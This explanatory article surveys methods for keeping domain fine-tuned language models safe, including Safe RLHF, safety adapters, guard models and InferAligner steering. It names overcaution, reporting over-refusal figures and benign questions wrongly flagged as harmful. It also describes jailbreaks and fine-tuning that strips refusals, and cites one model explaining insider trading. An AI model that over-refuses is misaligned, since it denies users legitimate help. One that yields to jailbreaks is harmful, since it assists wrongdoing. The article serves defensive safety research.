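# Separating harmlessness from helpfulness in language models customised for finance, medicine and mathematics

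## Specialised models and the two aims of alignment

A specialised language model is a general-purpose language model that a developer has trained further on material from one field, such as finance, medicine or mathematics. The extra training improves the model at tasks in that field, such as judging the mood of a financial news item or answering an exam question about a patient. It does not make the model safe, and it can weaken the original developer's safety training. Developers therefore need a model that is skilled in its field and reliably refuses to help with wrongdoing, and some researchers propose to achieve these two aims separately. Whether this can work depends on how developers build specialised models and on how researchers define "helpful" and "harmless" when measuring them.

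### From text predictor to specialist

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts a neural network's billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection drawn mostly from the web. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a string of similar questions, since both occur in the text it learned from. Given a request for a phishing email, it produces whatever continuation is likely, since it hasn't been trained to treat refusal as the right response.

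A second round of training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The two most common techniques, according to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In instruction tuning, the developer shows the model example requests with good responses. In RLHF, people compare alternative responses and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Both techniques can include harmful requests for which the good response is a refusal, which is how the model learns to refuse. The result is an aligned chat model. Many experiments in this field use Meta's Llama 2 family, which was released both as base models and as chat versions that had gone through this second round.

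Fine-tuning, the step that makes the specialist, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Qi and colleagues write it as a minimisation. Each training example *i* has a system prompt *sᵢ* (standing instructions from the developer), a user message *uᵢ* and a target response *aᵢ*. With *θ* for the existing weights, the developer looks for the change Δ*θ* that minimises

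Σᵢ −log *p*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

where *p* is the probability that the altered model gives to the target response. In words, the training shifts the weights until the answers in the dataset become as likely as possible. The formula has no term for anything else the model could do before. If the dataset consists of patient cases and correct diagnoses, the training rewards correct diagnoses, and any change in how the model handles a request for a forged prescription is a side effect.

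Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Where the original model uses a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as *W* but is determined by far fewer trainable numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that the narrow side of *B* and *A* is 8, has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, but notes that full fine-tuning can potentially produce higher quality.

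An adapter can change a model's behaviour even when the original weights stay fixed, because it contributes to every answer the model produces. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, the legal and financial information company, found early on that relatively simple LoRA fine-tuning improved its models on the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse.

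### Two starting points

The safety problem in fine-tuning depends on whether a developer starts from a raw base model or an aligned chat model. A raw base model has never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a specialised model built on it still needs that training. An aligned chat model has already had it, but fine-tuning may undo some of its effect. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safety of aligned models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. They suggest two possible causes: catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old skills while learning new ones, and an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless.

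In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the raw base and chat versions of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on financial data. The model built from the base version gave harmful answers to 38.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for the model built from the chat version. The 38.4% figure does not show that financial fine-tuning destroys safety, because the base version had no safety training.

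The field's use of the term "base model" makes this mistake easy. Wang and colleagues use it for any pretrained model that is open-source or available through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers). OpenAI also uses it for whatever model a customer fine-tunes, including GPT-4o, an aligned chat model. Readers of any experiment on fine-tuning and safety should therefore check whether the starting weights had already gone through refusal training.

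### Helpful and harmless

Helpfulness and harmlessness come from a 2021 proposal by Amanda Askell and colleagues to call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. In *Position*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a helpful model as one that gives useful, accurate and relevant assistance, an honest model as one that is truthful and open about its limits, and a harmless model as one that avoids causing harm through biased, offensive or unethical output.

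Research on specialised models usually defines the aims of alignment more narrowly. It treats helpfulness as skill at the domain's tasks. Harmlessness in full means not producing output that injures people or assists wrongdoing, but most studies reduce it to refusing harmful requests. This research mostly drops honesty as a separate aim, although accuracy covers part of it. Under these definitions, a medical model could refuse every request for help with a crime and still injure someone by confidently giving a wrong dose.

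A helpful answer is often also the harmless one. If a retired teacher asks a financial assistant whether to put her whole pension into one company's shares, the most helpful answer explains the danger of depending on a single company, which also protects her.

Medicine has harder cases, such as when a nurse, a worried parent and a person considering suicide all ask, in the same words, how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult. The wording doesn't reveal who is asking. A plain answer would help the nurse and the parent but could endanger the person considering suicide, while a flat refusal would withhold information that people need to prevent an injury.

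Even a mathematics question can sometimes serve a harmful purpose. Calculating how many cash deposits of under $10,000 it would take to bank $250,000 is a school-level division problem, but it is also the first step in evading the report that American banks must file on cash deposits above $10,000. More commonly, a harmful request to a mathematics model has nothing to do with mathematics, as when someone asks a homework tutor how to make a weapon.

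Huang and colleagues argue from such conflicts that no fixed ranking of the aims is adequate. Expert users may want helpfulness and honesty ahead of strict harmlessness, whereas vulnerable users often need the opposite. The priorities can change even within one financial advisory relationship, from exploring options at the start to disclosing risks when the client invests. If they are right, any safety component separate from the specialised model will be difficult to get right, because it needs some information about who is asking and why.

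### Attack success rate, over-refusal and alignment tax

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse or answers harmfully, as scored by a judge, usually another language model. A lower rate is safer. Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request. The alignment tax is the loss of task performance that safety training causes.

To see how the measures interact, suppose a medical model receives 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate medical questions, once before safety training and once after.

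| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 38 | 2 |
| Legitimate questions refused | 1 | 9 |
| Legitimate questions answered correctly | 60 | 54 |

ASR falls from 38% to 2%, over-refusal rises from 1% to 9%, and the alignment tax is 6 percentage points. Most of that tax comes from over-refusal. Before safety training, the model got 60 right out of the 99 questions it attempted, or 60.6%. Afterwards it got 54 right out of 91, or 59.3%. The model has lost very little medical knowledge but declines to answer more often. A multiple-choice exam on which the model always picks an option would show almost none of this, so a study that reports only exam accuracy can miss the extra refusals, which a working doctor would notice first.

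Attack success rate (ASR) alone is equally easy to misread, since a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. Huang and colleagues cite research in which models often chose safe responses over helpful ones after alignment training.

Studies also measure harmfulness differently, so comparing their scores takes care. Wang and colleagues use GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each response is harmful and report the percentage that are. Qi and colleagues use 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and have GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" counts only responses graded 5, so it excludes a response graded 4 that Wang and colleagues' method might well count as harmful. Results also depend on whether the requests are made directly or through a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

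### The domain tests

Helpfulness in these studies usually means accuracy on a few public benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues' choice is typical. They test their finance models on FPB (Financial PhraseBank) and FiQA SA, where the model judges the sentiment of short financial texts, and on Headline, where it makes judgments about news headlines. They test their medical model on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with detailed patient profiles, and their mathematics model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems that need several steps of reasoning.

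These tests differ widely in difficulty for a small model. The specialists that Wang and colleagues built on the raw version of Llama 2 scored 92.9% in finance, 42.7% in medicine and 39.0% in mathematics. The finance test, sentiment classification, is a narrow task, so preserving the 92.9% score does not show that a safety method would also preserve the ability to write a well-argued investment recommendation. GSM8K is a more demanding test of whether ability is preserved, because an error at any step can make the final answer wrong.

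### How firms customise models in 2026

Many firms customise a frontier model, one of the strongest commercial systems, without fine-tuning it. They rely on prompting, which means putting instructions, examples and documents into each request, and often give the model tools such as a search over the firm's files. Google Cloud advises customers of its Gemini models to start with prompting and, if they still need fine-tuning, to use a dataset of perhaps 100 or more labelled examples. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes new misuse safeguards for Claude models that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including financial and healthcare firms. A firm that prompts a frontier model gets the laboratory's safety training along with the model's skill, so it has much less reason to supply harmlessness separately.

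Prompting and tools have limits, though. The software company C3 AI tested models on coding in its proprietary system, which public training data does not cover. Lorica reports a pass rate of 11% when the models retrieved the relevant documents. Agents and tools brought frontier models to around 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

Firms that train their own model generally choose an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download and alter. In healthcare and finance, the motive is often confidentiality. Falconer (2026), an employee of the data-software company Confluent, writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that sending data to an outside company's API is frequently not an option in these fields. Kulp (2026) reports in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that such models were still far from the norm in business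 in August 2026 but were more popular in highly regulated industries.

Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many different models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of the gateway's tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Those tokens accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Both figures count every kind of use, so they don't measure how many of the models had any domain training.

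Thomson Reuters combines its own specialised model with others in CoCounsel, its AI assistant. After a disappointing start with LoRA, the company took Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, then trained it further in several stages. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, and the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million. Lorica estimates that the resulting model does only 5 to 10% of the work in CoCounsel, with Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones doing the rest.

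Fine-tuning of closed models through their providers has become harder to get. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working when the underlying models shut down on 14 January. *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, advertised the Bedrock service as the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model, and only in one region. The model reached the end of its life there on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The Llama models on the same list have since either shut down or closed to new fine-tuning jobs, so Amazon's own Nova models are the only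 text models on it that customers can still start to tune. Google Cloud is the main exception. It lets customers tune Gemini on worked examples, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, or by reinforcement learning against scores they define.

Many of the models available for customisation are now open-weight. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) covers models from 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers training of the Chinese families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Several of the AWS models are labelled "Instruct", meaning they have already been trained to follow instructions, and every Llama model on the Bedrock list was an Instruct version. Customers of such services are therefore more likely to have a model that forgets how to refuse requests during customisation than one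 that never learned to.

Most safety experiments on specialised models use models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Half of the twelve models that AWS added to SageMaker fall in that range, so the experiments cover sizes that firms can readily buy and tune. They are much less informative about larger systems. The biggest open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion parameters, as Gillin notes, and a 7-billion-parameter model such as Llama 2 is far weaker than anything at the frontier. Results from a model that small are reasonable evidence about a small specialised model running on a hospital's own machines, but only a first guess about a frontier model with a medical prompt.

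## The argument for supplying harmlessness separately

A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines takes on responsibility for the model's safety as well as its medical skill. It could repeat the alignment training that the original developer carried out, or it could train for medicine alone and get harmlessness from somewhere else. The case for getting it from somewhere else rests on four premises:

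1. Fine-tuning on domain data yields models that are unsafe, or less safe than the models they started from.
2. Full alignment training for each specialist costs too much in data, computing, expertise or accuracy.
3. A developer can add harmlessness to a specialist without disturbing its domain skill.
4. The harmlessness that the developer adds covers the harms the specialist can do.

If all four premises hold, developers should train specialists for skill and add harmlessness separately. The fourth premise usually goes unstated. Wang and colleagues make most of this argument. They object that instruction tuning and RLHF need complex training and extensive resources, and they propose aligning the model only when it is in use.

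### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is close to certain for a specialist built on a raw base model. For one built on an aligned chat model, it would be false if refusals survived ordinary domain training, and the evidence on that varies with the model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the average attack success rate of a conventionally safety-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model by 11.58 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues' chat-based finance model still gave almost no harmful answers to plainly worded requests.

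Premise 2 compares separate safety with *full* alignment training, so it is weaker if some other kind of training needs fewer resources and works nearly as well. If a developer could get a safe, accurate model by mixing a few hundred refusals into the medical dataset, the many resources that full alignment needs would not be a reason to supply harmlessness separately.

To refute premise 3, an experiment would have to show that the added safety lowers domain accuracy or makes the specialist model refuse legitimate questions. Premise 3 is also in some tension with premise 1. If training for skill damages safety because both depend on the same weights, training for safety might also damage skill. Someone who accepts both premises needs a way to add safety without damaging skill.

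Premise 4 would be false if a specialist model refused general harmful requests but still helped with prescription fraud or wrote misleading investment advice. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, give some reason to expect this. Their safety dataset covers 19 categories of harm, but they write that legal, medical and financial uses need further expert annotation because some specialised fields carry risks outside those categories.

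Coverage is harder still when the harm in a request depends on earlier messages. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a post promoting militaristic aggression, is refused, and then asks for one encouraging people to build a strong national defence. The second request would look harmless to a safety component that checks one message at a time. Wider coverage can also threaten premise 3. A component that catches subtle financial fraud has to judge requests that resemble legitimate questions about tax and disclosure, so it is more likely to refuse those questions wrongly.

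### Four meanings of "decoupling"

Researchers use "decoupling" to refer to several ways of separating harmlessness from helpfulness. These methods differ in where they put the harmlessness and in whether a developer can replace it without retraining the specialised model.

| What is separate | Where harmlessness ends up | Replaceable on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and reward signals | The model's ordinary weights | No |
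| Weights | An adapter or patch | Yes, if the developer keeps a copy of the specialist without it |
| Activation vectors | Vectors added while the model runs | Yes |
| Guard model | A second model that checks requests or answers | Yes |

### Separate labels: Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a rater compares two answers and gives one overall preference. When the question is how to become a serial killer, the rater has to weigh a complete, well-organised answer against a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead had raters mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between raters was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

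The two sets of rankings train two scoring models. The reward model gives a helpfulness score *R*(*y*, *x*) to answer *y* for prompt *x*, and learns from comparisons through the formula

*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*R*(*y*₁, *x*) − *R*(*y*₂, *x*))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The cost model gives a harmfulness score *C*(*y*, *x*) and learns in the same way which of two answers is more harmful. It also learns from the safety labels to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. The language model's training then has the objective

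maximise E[*R*(*y*, *x*)] subject to E[*C*(*y*, *x*)] + *d* ≤ 0

where E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers, and *d* is a number the developer chooses. A larger *d* demands a lower average cost.

Dai and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. Writing *J_R* for the average reward and *J_C* for the average cost plus *d*, the training looks for

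min over *θ*, max over λ ≥ 0, of −*J_R*(*θ*) + λ*J_C*(*θ*)

The method alternates between updating the model's weights *θ* and updating λ. λ rises while the model exceeds the cost limit, so that harm counts for more, and falls once the model meets the limit, so that helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weightings between 0.01 and 100, and none performed as well as the adjustable one.

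Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a model with basic instruction training, reduced the share of its answers that raters marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters also found the final model more helpful. Ji and colleagues later used three models to compare separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness with single labels covering both. With separate labels, the trained model beat its starting version on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons, against 86.1% to 88.6% with single labels. Helpfulness also improved more with separate labels. But they used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the single ones, so the gain may come partly from the algorithm.

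The limit applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still give an extremely harmful answer. Suppose *d* is zero and a model gives 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +50. The average is −0.49, which is within the limit. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every answer but relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

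The cost model also makes mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. Safe RLHF's cost model scored a reply that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting as unsafe. The paper attributes this to sensitivity to keywords and to training on comparisons, which force the model to rank one of two harmless answers as more harmful. With *k* answers to a prompt there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model on absolute labels, and count any content that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. That rule would suit a medical model badly, because a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose needs information that could also assist wrongdoing.

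Safe RLHF has a more basic drawback for a firm with a finished specialist model, because it is a form of full alignment training. It separates judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness but trains one set of weights on both. Dai and colleagues call its financial costs substantial and recommend adding checks before and after the model as well. The method's success therefore doesn't support premise 3, and its costs are evidence for premise 2.

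### Separate components

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter for harmlessness on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, using no general data. On the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40.05% to 7.80%, while accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 70.2%. Training all the weights on the same safety data cut the jailbreak rate to 0.05% but lowered mathematics accuracy to 60.4%. Adding 12,000 general examples to this full-weight training raised mathematics accuracy by only one point and increased the jailbreak rate to 16.25%.

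Full training did more damage to Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 54.48% to 9.34%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model can't simply have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues inspected such models and found that they often refused benign instructions. With the adapter, the score was 53.49%.

These results are good evidence that a developer can add safety without losing much skill, given the right method. They are less direct evidence about specialised models, because Mou and colleagues started from general chat models and tested general abilities. The adapter also reduced performance more on a third model, Mistral 7B, whose MMLU score fell from 56.81% to 53.36%.

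Harmlessness can also come from vectors added to a model's activations, as in Wang and colleagues' InferAligner, or from a separate guard model, which leaves the specialist unchanged. Ji and colleagues trained a guard on their safety labels. It judged 93% of question-and-answer pairs correctly and wrongly flagged 7.65% of the safe ones. Llama Guard, Meta's equivalent, judged 78% correctly and wrongly flagged 5.54% of the safe ones. The same labels can also be used to retrain a model, but retraining changes the model itself.

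### Why one kind of separation does not bring another

A successful adapter does not establish that safety occupies its own region inside a model, which a developer could protect during domain training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which alignment training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, and the removal had no selective effect on harm.

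Mou and colleagues found that their safety adapter acted largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. The two results are compatible, because an added component can avoid interfering with existing skills even if the model has no region that serves safety alone. But the adapter's success does not show that a method for isolating "safety weights" during medical fine-tuning will work.

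A guard model can work no matter how entangled safety and skill are, because it never alters the specialist model. For the same reason, its success is not evidence of how the specialist itself behaves. Anyone who can run the weights without the guard gets the unprotected model, which matters far more if a hospital publishes the weights than if it keeps the model behind an interface.

*BeaverTails* (2023), the predecessor of Ji and colleagues' dataset, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness reward and its safety label. This is a good reason to measure the two qualities separately, but it doesn't prove that they depend on separate mechanisms or show whether a model could lose one and keep the other.

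### Reuse and changes of policy

Supplying harmlessness separately is attractive in practice mainly because one safety component could serve many specialised models. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a component for companies that fine-tune models for customers. The method alternates between fine-tuning a model on harmful and ordinary examples to erode its safety, and training a LoRA patch to restore refusals while preserving ordinary answers. The provider makes one patch for each original model and adds it to every customer's version. Adding it takes about half a second per customer.

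Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful data until it responded safely to only 10 to 18% of test requests. The patch raised this to 100%. It lowered the accuracy of a version fine-tuned for GSM8K by half a percentage point. The patch works only on descendants of the model it was made for, so a firm with a Llama specialist and a Qwen specialist would need two. A jailbreak that defeats a patch may also work on every specialist that relies on it.

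Separation also makes policy easier to change. *LARA*, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), uses Safe RLHF's trade-off between reward and cost but applies it while the model generates text, leaving the model's weights frozen. Adapters allow updates as new attacks appear. Mou and colleagues introduced 15 types of jailbreak in three batches, and the attack success rate on their separate jailbreak test fell after each batch, from 40.05% to 14.55% overall, while the mathematics score dropped by one point. A bank could respond in this way to a new rule on investment advice without retraining its financial model, though it would need to test the combination again.

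### The case for building safety in

Opponents argue that safety added at the end of training is shallow, and that developers should attend to safety at every stage. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects the evidence that late-added safety is shallow, including findings that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response and that later fine-tuning pulls models back towards what they learned in pretraining.

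Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, therefore changed the pretraining text itself. They scored web documents for harmfulness, rewrote risky ones to explain the dangers, and turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. They also marked unsafe passages with a tag, so that the model could later avoid text likely to produce the tag. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, had an attack success rate of 8.4%, compared with 38.8% without these measures, though over-refusal rose modestly.

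The timing of safety interventions seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared starting them at the beginning of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, 20% through and 60% through. The later starts often produced the safest models and the ones that best withstood benign fine-tuning.

Studies disagree about whether building harmlessness into pretraining makes a model less capable. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, reports only a marginal effect on general ability. But when Shang and colleagues gave SafeLM and its conventional counterpart the same later training, SafeLM was substantially less capable.

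Much of the evidence that alignment is shallow concerns models that were trained to refuse and then fine-tuned. A harmlessness component added after domain training avoids being eroded by it, at least until the firm fine-tunes again. This does not answer Maini and colleagues' deeper objection that alignment leaves harmful knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can draw it out. In medicine, though, the model often needs that knowledge to do its job. An AI assistant for pharmacists needs information about lethal doses, so no stage of training could safely leave it out.

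Few firms that customise models could afford to pretrain one, but they may be able to transfer safety from a model that someone else pretrained. Shang and colleagues had a conventional model, the student, write responses to safety prompts, and trained it to match the probabilities that SafeLM, the teacher, gave for each next word. Fine-tuning on GSM8K afterwards raised the student's ASR by 5.00 points, less than half the 11.58-point rise after conventional safety training. The student also averaged 48.20% on tests of general ability, compared with 27.42% for the teacher, and the method also worked on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The harmlessness here comes from a separate, reusable source but becomes part of the model's own weights before anyone specialises it. If this protection holds up under financial and medical fine-tuning, premise 1 will be weaker for models that have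 it, and they will have less need for a component added afterwards.

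## The 2024 experiment on finance, medicine and mathematics models

The proposal to add harmlessness to financial, medical and mathematical models without retraining them goes back to InferAligner, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2024. They built a specialist model for each field on the base version of Llama 2 and took the harmlessness from the chat version, without changing the specialists' weights. The attack success rate on plainly worded harmful requests fell from between 31.6% and 38.4% to zero, and accuracy in each field stayed the same to a tenth of a percentage point. This looks like strong support for premise 3, that a developer can add harmlessness without disturbing domain skill, but its strength depends on how the method works and on what else a developer could have done with the same two models.

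### How InferAligner works

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Earlier steering methods, such as one for making answers more truthful, took the vector from the model they were altering. InferAligner takes it from another model and adds it only when a request appears harmful.

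The vector is a difference of means. Wang and colleagues took 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, put each into the template that the model uses for conversations, and recorded the activation at the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer. For each layer *l* they computed

*vₗ* = (average of *aₗ*(*P*) over harmful prompts) − (average of *aₗ*(*P*) over harmless prompts)

where *aₗ*(*P*) is the last-token activation for prompt *P*. They then divided *vₗ* by its own length, so that only its direction remained. Anything that all the prompts share, such as the template, cancels out in the subtraction. The vector keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets, which includes harmfulness but may include other things too.

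They made one such vector from the specialist, *sₗ*, and one from the aligned chat model, *θₗ*. The specialist's vector detects harmful requests, through a gate *g*:

*g* = 1 if *aₗ*(*P*) · *sₗ* + *bₗ* > 0, otherwise *g* = 0

The dot product measures how far the prompt's activation lies in the harmful direction, and the bias *bₗ* sets the threshold. Wang and colleagues set *bₗ* to minus the average dot product over all 128 prompts, which puts the threshold halfway between the harmful average and the harmless one. Raising *bₗ* makes the gate open more easily. They suggest that, for convenience, a developer can use the gate from the most accurate layer to control all the other layers.

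The chat model's vector changes the answer. If *x′ₗ* is the specialist's original activation, the altered one is

*xₗ* = *x′ₗ* + *α g θₗ*

where *α* is the strength of the steering. For 7-billion-parameter models, the method makes this change at every token position in twelve middle layers, with *α* set to 4.0 for Llama 2. The borrowed vectors come to 12 × 4,096, or 49,152 numbers, which is tiny next to the model's 7 billion weights. While the gate is closed, *g* is zero and the specialist runs exactly as it did before.

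Although the vector points from harmless to harmful, adding it makes the specialist model safer. The chat model is about to refuse when a harmful prompt ends, so its average activation there probably reflects the coming refusal as well as the harmful topic. Adding the vector therefore pushes the specialist towards the state in which the chat model refuses. Later experiments have tested more directly whether such directions cause refusal. Wang and colleagues expected the transfer to work because they suspected that models without safety training can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but make poor use of the distinction.

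### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that the developer used four prompts instead of 128. In the specialist, the harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 4). The harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, −1), with an average of (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so

*s* = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

The dot products of the four prompts with *s* are 6.4, 6.0, 1.4 and 1.0. Their average is 3.7, so *b* = −3.7. Three new requests then arrive:

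| Request | Activation | *a* · *s* | *a* · *s* + *b* | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to forge a prescription | (5, 2) | 4.6 | 0.9 | Open |
| How to treat a sprained ankle | (3, 1) | 2.6 | −1.1 | Closed |
| A pharmacist's question about lethal doses | (4, 2) | 4.0 | 0.3 | Open |

Suppose the chat model's harmful average is (2, 6) and its harmless average is (2, 1). The difference is (0, 5), so *θ* = (0, 1). With *α* = 4, the forgery request moves from (5, 2) to (5, 6). The ankle question stays at (3, 1), and the specialist answers it as usual.

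The pharmacist's question is legitimate and only just crosses the threshold, but it still gets the full shift of 4, from (4, 2) to (4, 6), because the gate is either open or closed. Lowering *b* to −4.2 would close the gate for the pharmacist and leave it open for the forger, but it would also let through any harmful request with a dot product between 3.7 and 4.2. Raising *b* to −2.5 would catch those requests, but it would also open the gate for the sprained ankle question.

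### The specialists and the tests

Wang and colleagues trained the finance model on instruction data from FinGPT, an open-source project for financial language models, which includes tasks such as answering questions and extracting relations between companies. They trained the medical model on MedQA's training questions and the mathematics model on GSM8K's, including the worked reasoning. They added 10,000 ordinary conversations to the finance data to preserve the model's ability to hold a conversation. They also added as many conversations as domain examples to each of the other two datasets. The conversations came from UltraChat, a collection generated by ChatGPT.

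This mixture probably explains why the undefended specialist models gave harmful answers to only about a third of harmful requests. Conversations written by ChatGPT contain many of its stock phrases, including disclaimers. When asked to instruct users in insider trading, one mathematics model began with a disclaimer that, as an AI language model, it had no personal opinions, and then explained how to do it.

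The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions on subjects such as identity theft, malware and fake news. The harmless ones came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues used 64 of the harmful prompts for the vectors and the other 456 as their main safety test. They also put 50 of those 456 into each of ten jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios and strings of characters optimised to defeat refusals, which made 500 jailbreak prompts.

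GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers, explaining its reasoning before giving each verdict. It was right on 98.2% of 120 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, compared with 78.3% for the best of three alternative judging methods. Its instructions were to count an answer as harmful if it gave instructions for wrongdoing, even if it then advised against following them, and to count gibberish and general explanations without specific instructions as harmless. Counting gibberish as harmless is sensible when judging harm, but it favours steering, because a vector strong enough to make a model incoherent would also give it a high safety score.

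### Results

The table gives attack success rates on plainly worded requests and on jailbreaks, then accuracy on the domain tests. Each cell lists the percentages for finance, medicine and mathematics, in that order.

| Specialist | Plain requests (ASR) | Jailbreaks (ASR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on raw Llama 2, no defence | 38.4 / 31.6 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 21.4 / 42.2 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
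| Same, with Self-Reminder prompt | 25.0 / 29.2 / 14.9 | 34.8 / 25.8 / 37.2 | 92.8 / 43.4 / 38.0 |
| Same, with Goal Priority prompt | 21.3 / 11.0 / 7.5 | 25.8 / 13.6 / 4.2 | 92.4 / 43.8 / 39.3 |
| Same, with InferAligner | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
| Built on raw Llama 2, with 100 safety examples in training | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.4 / 0.6 / 14.0 | 92.9 / 40.1 / 36.7 |
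| Built on Llama 2 chat | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 93.7 / 40.6 / 36.8 |

InferAligner had the lowest attack success rate in every field, for both plain requests and jailbreaks, though on plain medical requests it tied at zero with the specialist model that had safety examples in its training. Across the three fields, none of the 1,368 plain requests and only one of the 1,500 jailbreak prompts succeeded against it.

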